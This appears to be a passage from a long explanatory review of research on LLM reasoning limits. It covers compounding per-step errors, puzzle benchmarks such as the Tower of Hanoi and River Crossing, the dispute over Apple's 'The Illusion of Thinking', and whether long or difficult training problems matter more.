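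LLM Complexity was steadier than trace length when the prompt changed, but mostly because of one version that told models not to give any reasoning. That instruction affects how much a model writes at first. It matters less for LLM Complexity, because the follow-up prompt asks the model to review its reasoning until the trace reaches 16,000 tokens. Among the other five versions, trace length was slightly steadier by average correlation (0.931 against 0.905), although Kendall's τ was higher for LLM Complexity (0.844 against 0.824).

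The best evidence for LLM Complexity is in the last row, where the tasks involve applying rules about airline baggage fees, basketball transactions and taxes, each at three levels of difficulty. The models' task rankings agreed much more closely when based on LLM Complexity than when based on trace length. But with only nine tasks, a few changes in rank can change the correlation a lot.

Wu and colleagues also used the score to order training examples from easy to hard for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy on task types included in the training was 44.4%, compared with 44.2% when they ordered the examples by length. Accuracy on new task types was 48.3%, compared with 45.4%, but the results varied by four or five points between runs. These differences are too small to show that the combined score is a better guide to difficulty than length.

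### How output length affects the score

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues compared LLM Complexity with three properties of the tasks. Its average rank correlation was 0.602 with the length of the required answer, 0.328 with the memory that a standard algorithm needs, and 0.278 with worst-case time. LLM Complexity therefore correlated most strongly with answer length, one of the factors that a measure of complexity should exclude, although a correlation of 0.6 is only just significant for 12 tasks.

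A longer answer usually takes more work to find, which may help explain why the largest Nemotron model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting 80 numbers than on subset sum. The answer itself doesn't use up the token budget, because the model writes it after the researchers cut the trace. One way to test whether answer length matters would be to ask for the 40th smallest number instead of the whole sorted list. The model could still sort the numbers in its trace, but it would only have to write one number as its answer.

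Two of the paper's own tasks require equally long answers. In the first, the model must find four numbers in a list that add up to a target. In the second, no four numbers add up to the target, and the model must find the four whose sum comes closest. The prompts are similar, and the standard algorithm has the same worst-case time for both tasks. Yet models wrote an average of 1,968 tokens for the first task and 10,926 for the second.

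The likely reason is that a model can stop as soon as it finds four numbers with the right sum, but it has to rule out the alternatives to confirm that four numbers are the closest. This difference in the amount of search is close to what most people mean by intrinsic complexity. Trace length can reveal it here because the two tasks have nearly the same prompt length and the same output length.

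## When a long task fails, did the reasoning fail or did small errors add up?

A long task can fail even if none of its steps is difficult, because a small chance of error at every step adds up. This alone can make accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles grow. But the errors researchers have measured at each step often don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, and some long tasks fail because of a few particular steps.

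### How a constant error rate produces a collapse

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes a task of n steps with probability

p × p × … × p = p^n

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length of task at which the model's success falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

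*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that small gains in per-step accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. With s at 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

The table applies p^n to the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2^N − 1 moves, and to Checker Jumping, which takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves.

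| N | Hanoi moves | Hanoi, p = 0.999 | Hanoi, p = 0.9999 | Checker Jumping, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% | 92% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% | 89% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% | 85% |
| 14 | 16,383 | under 0.001% | 19% | 80% |

At p = 0.999, the model nearly always solves six disks and almost never solves twelve, although no step is harder. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so accuracy drops sharply as disks are added. In Checker Jumping, accuracy declines only gradually at the same error rate. Making ten times fewer errors shifts the sharp drop by just three or four disks, which is easy to mistake for a lack of progress.

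### Giving the model the plan

To test whether models fail in this way, Sinha and colleagues separated execution from planning. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their values and add them to a running total. The words determined each step and the dictionary contained all the knowledge needed, so the model had nothing to plan.

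In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word per turn and answered without a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn.

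The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given directly, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. The difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

The researchers then put many words into a single turn and looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a reasoning trace, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With a trace, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If p^n held exactly, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini one in about 540. Both models get more than 99.8% of steps right by this estimate, but GPT-5 can complete a task 18 times as long. The estimate is rough because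 the test checks only the final total, and a model may have corrected mistakes in its trace.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In the one-word-per-turn test, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The cause could be the growing amount of text or the model's earlier mistakes in it. Sinha and colleagues separated these two possible causes by editing the model's earlier answers so that conversations of the same length contained different shares of mistakes.

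Length and earlier mistakes both lowered accuracy. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Adding mistakes to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect called self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still got worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning traces showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the test removed old traces from the conversation.

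If accuracy changes from step to step, the chance of finishing without a mistake becomes

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each factor is the accuracy at that step when all earlier steps were right. Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it can't lower this product. It can't explain why models fail a test that allows no mistakes at all, though the harm from longer text can. Self-conditioning matters when a task allows some mistakes, or when a model could still recover.

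It may help explain why some long runs go completely wrong while others go well. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long tasks, describes this pattern in a test where models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed, and these rarely recovered. The survey calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

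A success curve falls whether the error rate is constant or rising, so its fall can't show which is happening. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore scored every step of a task with 400 records. For each record, Qwen3-8B had to write its number in the sequence, add two numbers and say whether its code had appeared before. The model made no numbering mistakes in 20 runs. Its first mistake in recognizing codes came before step 200 in seven runs, and after step 200 in 12 of the other 13. The error rate per step rose from about 0.2% to 1.1%.

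This rise doesn't show that the same step becomes more error-prone later in a run. The model missed many of the codes that repeated after 150 or 300 records, and those could appear only late. Its miss rate for codes that repeated after 5 or 40 records did not increase as the run went on. It did mistake new codes for old ones more often, with one such error before step 200 and 39 after, but by then there were also more old codes to confuse them with.

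Serval also added 10 to one of the model's record numbers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count, usually after one step. One wrong step can therefore make every later answer wrong, even if the model does each new addition correctly.

### What the shape of the curve can't show

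*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) requires the model to plan a sequence of actions itself. The prompt describes a maze's rooms, doors and keys, and the model must write out a route to the goal. The researchers can select mazes by depth (the number of actions in the solution), the number of locked doors that require a detour to fetch a key, and the proportion of distracting facts.

For the main test, they used mazes of 40 by 40 rooms with two keys and no distracting facts, so the prompts should be about equally long at every depth. Required answers still get longer. Success fell roughly exponentially with depth L:

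success = e^(−L/L₀)

L₀, the depth at which success falls to 37%, ranged from 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. This decay is equivalent to p^n, where p, the success rate per action, is e^(−1/L₀), or 98.8% for Gemini and 54% for Llama.

The other two settings also lowered success on paths of 40 to 60 actions. Every model did worse with more locked doors. When there were as many distracting facts as useful ones, Gemini's success fell from over 70% to about 20%. The appendix describes these facts as plausible but incorrect, such as connections that don't exist. If the prompt gives no way to tell which facts are false, the maze becomes ambiguous, and the drop is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary distraction.

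The exponential curve is consistent with independent errors, but the positions of the errors are not. With a constant error rate, a first mistake at step 5 would be equally likely in a 20-action problem and an 80-action one, but it was much more likely in the longer problem. The models also tended to leave out necessary actions, such as fetching a key, which looks more like a planning failure than a slip. Ramezanali and colleagues say that their mazes need very little search, but a longer route passes more side branches, which the model has to rule out. So the same curve can appear whether the model plans badly or carries out a good plan unreliably.

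Small errors can also add up without producing an exponential curve. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that the exponential p^n poorly fitted the results of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on repetitive tasks. One task was to give only the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, so the number of moves could grow while the puzzle stayed the same.

They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the task and cause a wrong token only once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: r, which reflects the level of noise, and q, roughly the number of different ways to go wrong. For a task of length c and q = 2, it simplifies to

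accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with p^n when both give 50% at 693 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Threshold model, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 173 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 347 | 71% | 94% |
| 693 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,386 | 25% | 16% |
| 2,772 | 6% | 4% |

Under the threshold model, accuracy stays high for longer and then drops faster, again without any step becoming harder. Raju and Netrapalli offer this as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses. Their formula fits most of the eight tasks well but fails completely in one case, and its second parameter makes any curve easier to fit. A version that assumes uncorrelated errors fits about as well, so the data don't settle how the errors build up.

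Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. The reported comparison doesn't control for how difficult the steps are, so it can't show whether length alone caused the drop.

### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors cause the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, correcting them at each step should prevent it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training.

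The system made every move correctly. It called the model at least three separate times for each move. Each prompt contained the solution strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. A program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the chosen position to the next call. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, because such answers were wrong more often.

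The effect of voting is easy to calculate if the right answer competes with only one wrong answer. With a required lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each answer has a probability of p = 0.999 of being correct, a system that accepts the first answer for each move has practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

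The error rate on single moves stayed about the same as the researchers added disks. This supports the worked example's assumption that Hanoi moves don't get harder, at least when each move has its own short prompt. But the errors weren't fully independent. Before the program discarded suspicious answers, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

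The result is strong evidence that the model can make each individual move. It doesn't show that the model could complete the puzzle on its own, because the researchers supplied the strategy and a program kept track of the position.

### Steps that voting can't fix

Checker Jumping needs far fewer moves, yet the same approach breaks down on it. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again supplied the strategy and asked for one move and the new board in each call. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the whole puzzle at low reasoning effort. LEAD is also the name of their method.

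| Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 checkers per side, but it solved the shorter puzzle with 13 per side only a fifth of the time. A constant error rate per move can't produce this pattern, because it would make success less likely with every added move.

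The errors came mostly from a few hard steps. On some of these, the model was wrong more than half the time, and voting then lowers accuracy. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, a right answer that comes up 40% of the time wins only 23% of the time. Different models had different hard steps, so the difficulty doesn't come from the puzzle's logic alone.

The mistakes on the hardest steps were mostly copying errors rather than errors of strategy. The models had to write out the whole board after each move, and o4-mini often left out a checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 added one. These rows get longer as the puzzle grows, so some steps get harder, but only because there is more to copy. In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk has its own number, which makes such errors less likely. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they haven't tested this.

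Their method gives the model a chance to recover. It first prompts the model for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree. If they don't, it prompts for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It discards sequences that contradict the moves already made, and a vote among the rest decides the next move.

Starting a sequence earlier can make a hard step easy. On the hardest step with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when the sequence began at that step, 74% when it began one move earlier, and 100% when it began two moves earlier. The improvement requires more tokens. With 13 checkers per side, LEAD raised o4-mini's success from 0% to 76% but used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

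### Does reliable execution count as reasoning?

Sinha and colleagues argue, with good reason, that a failure to carry out a known plan shouldn't count as an inability to reason. Someone who understands long division may still write down a wrong digit in a ten-page calculation, and we would blame carelessness, not a lack of understanding. The million-move result also supports this view, since a model could do each part of a puzzle that it would almost certainly fail to complete by itself.

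Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, take the opposite view. They define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps that stay consistent with the state of the problem, so losing a checker is a failure of reasoning. This view has some appeal too, because a single invalid line invalidates a proof, however good its overall idea.

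An abrupt collapse in accuracy doesn't show that a model is relying on shallow pattern matching, because a constant error rate per move also produces one on the Tower of Hanoi. Utsho and colleagues propose that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they also write the chance of solving that puzzle as approximately p raised to the number of moves, where p is the chance of getting each move right.

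A better argument for including execution is that careful reasoners check their work. With 13 checkers per side, the board has 27 cells, so a solver who counted them would notice that a board with 26 is wrong. Correcting nine out of ten mistakes would have the same effect as raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999, which lifts success on a 12-disk tower from 2% to 66%. A model that can't correct its mistakes will fail at many long problems even when its method is right, whether or not we call that ability reasoning.

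Checking can itself go wrong, though. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning traces hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

Even rare errors on easy problems matter to someone who relies on the answers. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes measuring the largest problem size up to which a model solves every instance correctly. This is a reasonable standard for reliability, but a single mistake sets the limit, so the measure reveals little about what the model can usually do. In the paper's multiplication example, the model must also reply with only the number, so it can't write out its working in the answer.

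An experiment could avoid the argument over definitions by independently varying whether the model receives the strategy and whether a program keeps track of the position. If only the strategy helps, the model was failing to plan. If only the tracking helps, the model had a workable plan but couldn't carry it out reliably. The million-move experiment provided both kinds of help, so it can't show how much each contributed.

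## What was the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking" about?

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and five colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models' accuracy falls to zero once puzzles get large enough. They suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied that the solutions to the largest puzzles were too long to write out, and that some puzzles had no solution. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, later accepted the paper.

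### Four puzzles and one size setting

The Apple researchers first compared models on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. Reasoning models had a larger lead over ordinary models on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones. This could be because the newer problems were harder or because the models had seen fewer of them in training. Human contestants did better in 2025, which suggests the second explanation, but the researchers could not test it with competition problems, so they turned to puzzles whose size they could set.

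Two of the puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges N blocks in three stacks by moving one top block at a time. A program checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

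"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

In the published version of "The Illusion of Thinking", Shojaee and colleagues varied complexity "by manipulating problem size N", so what they call complexity is the size parameter. An appendix adds a second measure, compositional depth, the number of moves a solution needs. Compositional depth doesn't put the four puzzles on a common scale of difficulty, because the models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that need about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that need about 10. The researchers acknowledge this and say they use complexity mainly to compare sizes of the same puzzle. Even within River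 Crossing, N isn't the only thing that changes, because the boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs and three people when there are more.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared ordinary and reasoning models given the same total number of tokens, so an ordinary model could make many short attempts for each long one by a reasoning model. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models had a clear advantage on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on large puzzles.

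Reasoning models also wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew. But near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the traces became shorter, although most attempts had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

Giving the models an algorithm hardly helped, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues consider this especially surprising because following instructions should take much less work than finding a solution. The prompt contained a complete procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, but for Checker Jumping it contained a trial-and-error search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, so the Checker Jumping experiment doesn't test whether it can carry out a known plan. Pushkin and Abbé later ran a better test by giving models the optimal strategy for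 both puzzles.

### Lawsen's three objections

Alex Lawsen responded within days with a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), drafted mostly by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen argued that the largest Hanoi answers risked exceeding the token limit, that many River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and that models could solve large Hanoi puzzles by writing a short program.

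The River Crossing objection is correct. The puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple researchers tested larger groups and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Lawsen adds that models lost credit for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but the comment includes no responses in which a model did so.

The objection about token limits changed between versions. The first version assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again after every move. An eight-disk puzzle would then take about 326,000 tokens, and models would reach the limit at six or seven disks, close to where they began to fail. Readers pointed out that models don't do this on large puzzles. The revised version counted each move once, at about ten tokens.

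| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

By this estimate, solutions to puzzles with 13 or more disks couldn't fit, but most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen concedes this and proposes that the models chose to stop early. His evidence is a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This shows that models sometimes stop on purpose, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

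For the third objection, Lawsen asked four models for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 had very high accuracy and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The models clearly knew the method. But the same function works for three disks or 15, so this test can't show whether larger towers are harder for a model. A model that writes the function avoids both the long answer and the thousands of steps it would otherwise have to carry out.

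The comment spread widely, and Lawsen later said that it wasn't a serious rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen says he intended it as "obvious satire". According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, used this in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* to defend the Apple researchers against people who had cited the comment as a refutation. The comment's origin is a good reason to check its arguments, but "The Illusion of Thinking" did include impossible puzzles, a mistake that Lawsen, not Claude, had noticed.

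### How the Apple researchers replied

Shojaee and colleagues answer several criticisms in an appendix to the revised paper. They removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They say they made the second change because the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs onward, but they don't say plainly that the River Crossing puzzles they removed had no solution.

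Their reply about token limits is stronger. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes only a few percent of the token budget. The first wrong move typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves with ten disks, and after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves with eight. Running out of tokens can't explain these failures. Rameshkumar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their graph problems.

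The reply doesn't fully rule out Lawsen's later suggestion that models chose to stop, because it doesn't report how many attempts ended early and how many contained an illegal move. The token limit may also still affect the 12-disk results, because the prompt requires the complete list of moves in the model's thinking, and two copies of that list would take about 82,000 tokens.

A small chance of error on each move would also produce early first mistakes. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong makes its first mistake around move 100 on average in any long puzzle. But the error rate can't be the same for every puzzle size. At 1% per move, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fail about a quarter of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten.

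Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model always choose the most probable token. R1's accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. They conclude that random choices over a long answer aren't the main cause of the collapse.

This temperature-zero test has two weaknesses. First, the most likely token can be wrong, so small errors can still add up without any randomness. Second, the researchers used only one puzzle of each size. At temperature zero, a model should give nearly the same answer to that puzzle every time, so its accuracy will be close to either 0% or 100%. Accuracy would then appear to collapse suddenly, whatever had caused the first failure.

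### Do the complexity labels fit these puzzles?

Lawsen also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The revised comment compares two puzzles:

| Puzzle | Moves in a solution | Choices at each move | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 1 | A fixed amount per move |
| Blocks World | Proportional to N | Up to about N² | Proportional to N for a nearly shortest solution, NP-hard for the shortest |

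This comparison helps explain how a model can make 100 correct Hanoi moves but fail a much shorter puzzle. The comparison depends on the solver's method, though. Most Hanoi positions allow three legal moves, but a solver who already knows the rule has only one choice.

The first version of the table also listed River Crossing as NP-hard and placed Blocks World in PSPACE, a class that contains every problem whose solutions are quick to check and probably many harder ones. These labels provide almost no information about the puzzles in the Apple study.

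Finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard when the blocks can start and end in any arrangement. But Shojaee and colleagues used only one start and one goal for each number of blocks, always following the same pattern, and their program accepted any valid solution. With six blocks, for example, the stacks start as A-B-C and D-E-F, listed from bottom to top, with a third stack empty. The goal is to have F-C-E-B-D-A in the first stack.

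One method solves this puzzle at every size. Moving blocks alternately from the second and first stacks onto the third gives the right order, F-C-E-B-D-A, but on the wrong stack. Moving the whole pile to the second stack reverses it, and moving it again to the first restores the order. This takes exactly 3N moves for N blocks and requires no search.

The wording of the prompt may have made the puzzle harder. Lawsen quotes a version that asks for the "minimum sequence of moves", while the prompt printed in the revised paper asks only for a sequence. A model that tried to prove its solution was the shortest would have done much more work than the checking program required.

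PSPACE is a misleading label even for the general form of Blocks World, because solutions are short and easy to check. River Crossing is NP-hard if the rules can forbid any combination of passengers, but the actor and agent version has only one puzzle for each combination of boat size and number of pairs. With a boat that holds three, only the puzzles with up to five pairs are solvable. Complexity theory describes how work grows as problems get larger without limit, so it can't be used to rank the difficulty of so few cases.

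These puzzles are also small. For N pairs, Utsho and colleagues count 2^(2N+1) possible arrangements of the people and the boat, which is 128 for three pairs. A computer can check them all instantly, but the models in the Apple study mostly failed from this size up. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. That seems doubtful for three pairs, which is the classic "jealous husbands" puzzle with the characters renamed. The unfamiliar names may have contributed more to the failures than a lack of examples did.

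### Solvable crossings and shorter answers

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using nearly the same prompts. They ran ten trials for each puzzle and included only solvable River Crossing puzzles, with up to 100 pairs and boats for two to four people.

Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, although their solutions are far shorter. Gemini used the most tokens on these two cases and had the lowest success rate with five pairs.

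The large puzzle is easy because a boat for four can always carry two complete pairs. Two pairs cross and one pair comes back, repeatedly, until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. No actor is separated from their agent, so the solver never has to check the safety rule. With a boat for three, at least one person sometimes has to travel without their partner, and most ways of doing this break the rule. The contrast is good evidence that a long answer alone doesn't cause failure, and that tight constraints can make a short puzzle hard.

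The results also weaken one of the Apple researchers' replies. Shojaee and colleagues argue that the impossible puzzles don't affect their conclusion, since most models already failed with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings. But Gemini had little trouble with any of the puzzles with a boat for two. The early failure was a limit of the models the Apple researchers tested, not of reasoning models in general.

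Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the peak at five pairs by saying that larger groups have more solutions, even with a boat for three. But by their own rule for which puzzles are solvable, larger groups have no solutions with that boat. The peak comes from comparing results for boats of different sizes.

In one Tower of Hanoi test, Gemini was asked for only a few moves at a time, to see whether long answers were the problem. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

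The researchers conclude that the model fails because of the puzzle's structure rather than the answer's length. The experiment is evidence against the token limit as an explanation. But one bad move in any reply still made the whole trial a failure, so a small chance of error on each move could add up as before. Even ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

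Other experiments show that eight disks is not a fixed limit. Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks using a weaker model, after they supplied the strategy and used voting to correct mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli used ten disks and labeled them in random order so that a model couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves.

### What newer models did in 2026

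In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles, including every Apple puzzle except Blocks World. They gave each puzzle at five or more difficulty levels and checked the answers with programs.

Two of the newer models did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also in the Apple study. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, solving about 80% of all the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro solved more than 70%. But Kimi K2, also newer, was the least reliable of the six. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept succeeding at levels where the other four often failed. GPT-5 Pro also got furthest on Checker Jumping. But it failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle with the most repetitive solution. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at that level.

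Average accuracy fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. Utsho and colleagues attribute such drops to complexity, which they define as a setting that can increase the number of possible states, the length of the solution or the interaction between constraints. Their experiment doesn't separate these causes. They also kept the token budget the same at higher levels and counted an attempt as a "collapse" if the model didn't complete a readable answer within that budget. Some collapses could therefore be attempts that ran out of tokens.

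Sudoku comes closest to a controlled comparison, because every puzzle and every answer is a string of 81 characters. The harder levels change how many cells are empty and how much backtracking the puzzle needs. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved the easiest level, and no model solved a harder one. Sudoku was therefore hard for the models at a fixed length, but accuracy started too low to show how it changes with complexity.

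Some other conclusions also need caution. Utsho and colleagues say that puzzles with very many possible states, such as Rubik's Cube, often cause the earliest collapse. But all six models solved the first three levels of Rubik's Cube, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth. The checking program for Checker Jumping, as printed, also lets a checker jump over one of its own color, which the rules forbid, so it may have accepted some invalid solutions.

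The study didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't show at what puzzle size their accuracy collapses, or whether it still collapses at the sizes tested.

### Which of the original claims survive?

The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested did stop solving these puzzles at sizes where the answers fit easily within the token limit. Removing the impossible puzzles doesn't change this for the other three kinds of puzzle. But the size at which a model fails depends heavily on the model and the help it gets, and the paper's graphs can't show whether longer answers, more steps or harder choices caused the failure.

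The three ranges of performance also seem plausible for the models in the study. Ordinary models can solve easy puzzles without a long reasoning trace, and extra reasoning helps on harder ones until it is no longer enough. Both kinds of model will score zero once the puzzles are hard enough, so this pattern doesn't require a special kind of failure on the hardest puzzles.

The drop in reasoning effort is real for some models, but calling it a fundamental limit goes too far. Estermann and Wattenhofer saw a similar drop in o3-mini on the Tents puzzle, but not in the other models they tested. A model that predicts a task will be too long may write a general method and a careless answer instead of working through every move. This behavior could come from training, and different training might change it.

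The broadest claim, about barriers to general reasoning, doesn't follow from these experiments. Someone who understands the Tower of Hanoi might well write a program instead of listing 1,023 moves by hand. Reasoning ability can also be partial. A model can explain a method and write a correct program for it, yet be unreliable at carrying out the steps itself, and a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish these abilities.

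The two sides disagree most about whether tools should count. Shojaee and colleagues compare the puzzles to an exam in which students must solve integrals by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answers, wants to see whether they understand the method. Shojaee and colleagues also doubt that a model which can't follow steps reliably could write complex code or coordinate several tools. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why the debate should be about the language model alone when chatbots already combine it with tools such as a program that runs code.

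The exam comparison is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do without help. The doubt about tools is a prediction, and *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) offers some evidence against it. Two leading models failed on deep circuit problems without tools. When they could write and run code, their accuracy at each step stayed much more stable as the circuits got deeper. They could therefore use a tool well on problems whose steps they couldn't carry out reliably themselves.

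## Which other findings about model reasoning change once length or difficulty is controlled?

Length and difficulty are also easy to confuse in research on training reasoning models, interpreting their traces, and measuring how fast their abilities are growing. In all three areas, well-known findings become weaker or narrower once researchers hold either length or difficulty fixed.

### Are long training problems better than difficult ones?

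Developers often train reasoning models on solved problems with complete reasoning traces. Difficult problems seem to make the best training examples, but they also tend to have long traces, so either difficulty or length could explain the benefit. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, concluded that trace length matters more than difficulty.

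One study compared training sets that had the same number of examples and reasoning traces of similar length but differed in difficulty. In one comparison, each "long" example joined two unrelated easy problems, such as how long 48 blacksmiths need to shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs are left over when 25,197,624 are put into packs of four. Each "difficult" example was a single hard problem, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME competition after training on either set. A smaller Qwen model did better after training on the joined problems than on the hard ones.

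In another comparison, a language model wrote both the long and the difficult problems, using four mathematical concepts in each. Each long problem was meant to have several fairly easy parts, and each difficult one a single hard question. The smaller Qwen model scored 13.3% on AIME after training on the long problems and 10% after training on the difficult ones, a difference of one problem out of 30.

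These comparisons suggest that difficulty made little difference at similar trace lengths. They can't show that length matters, because Shen and colleagues held it fixed.

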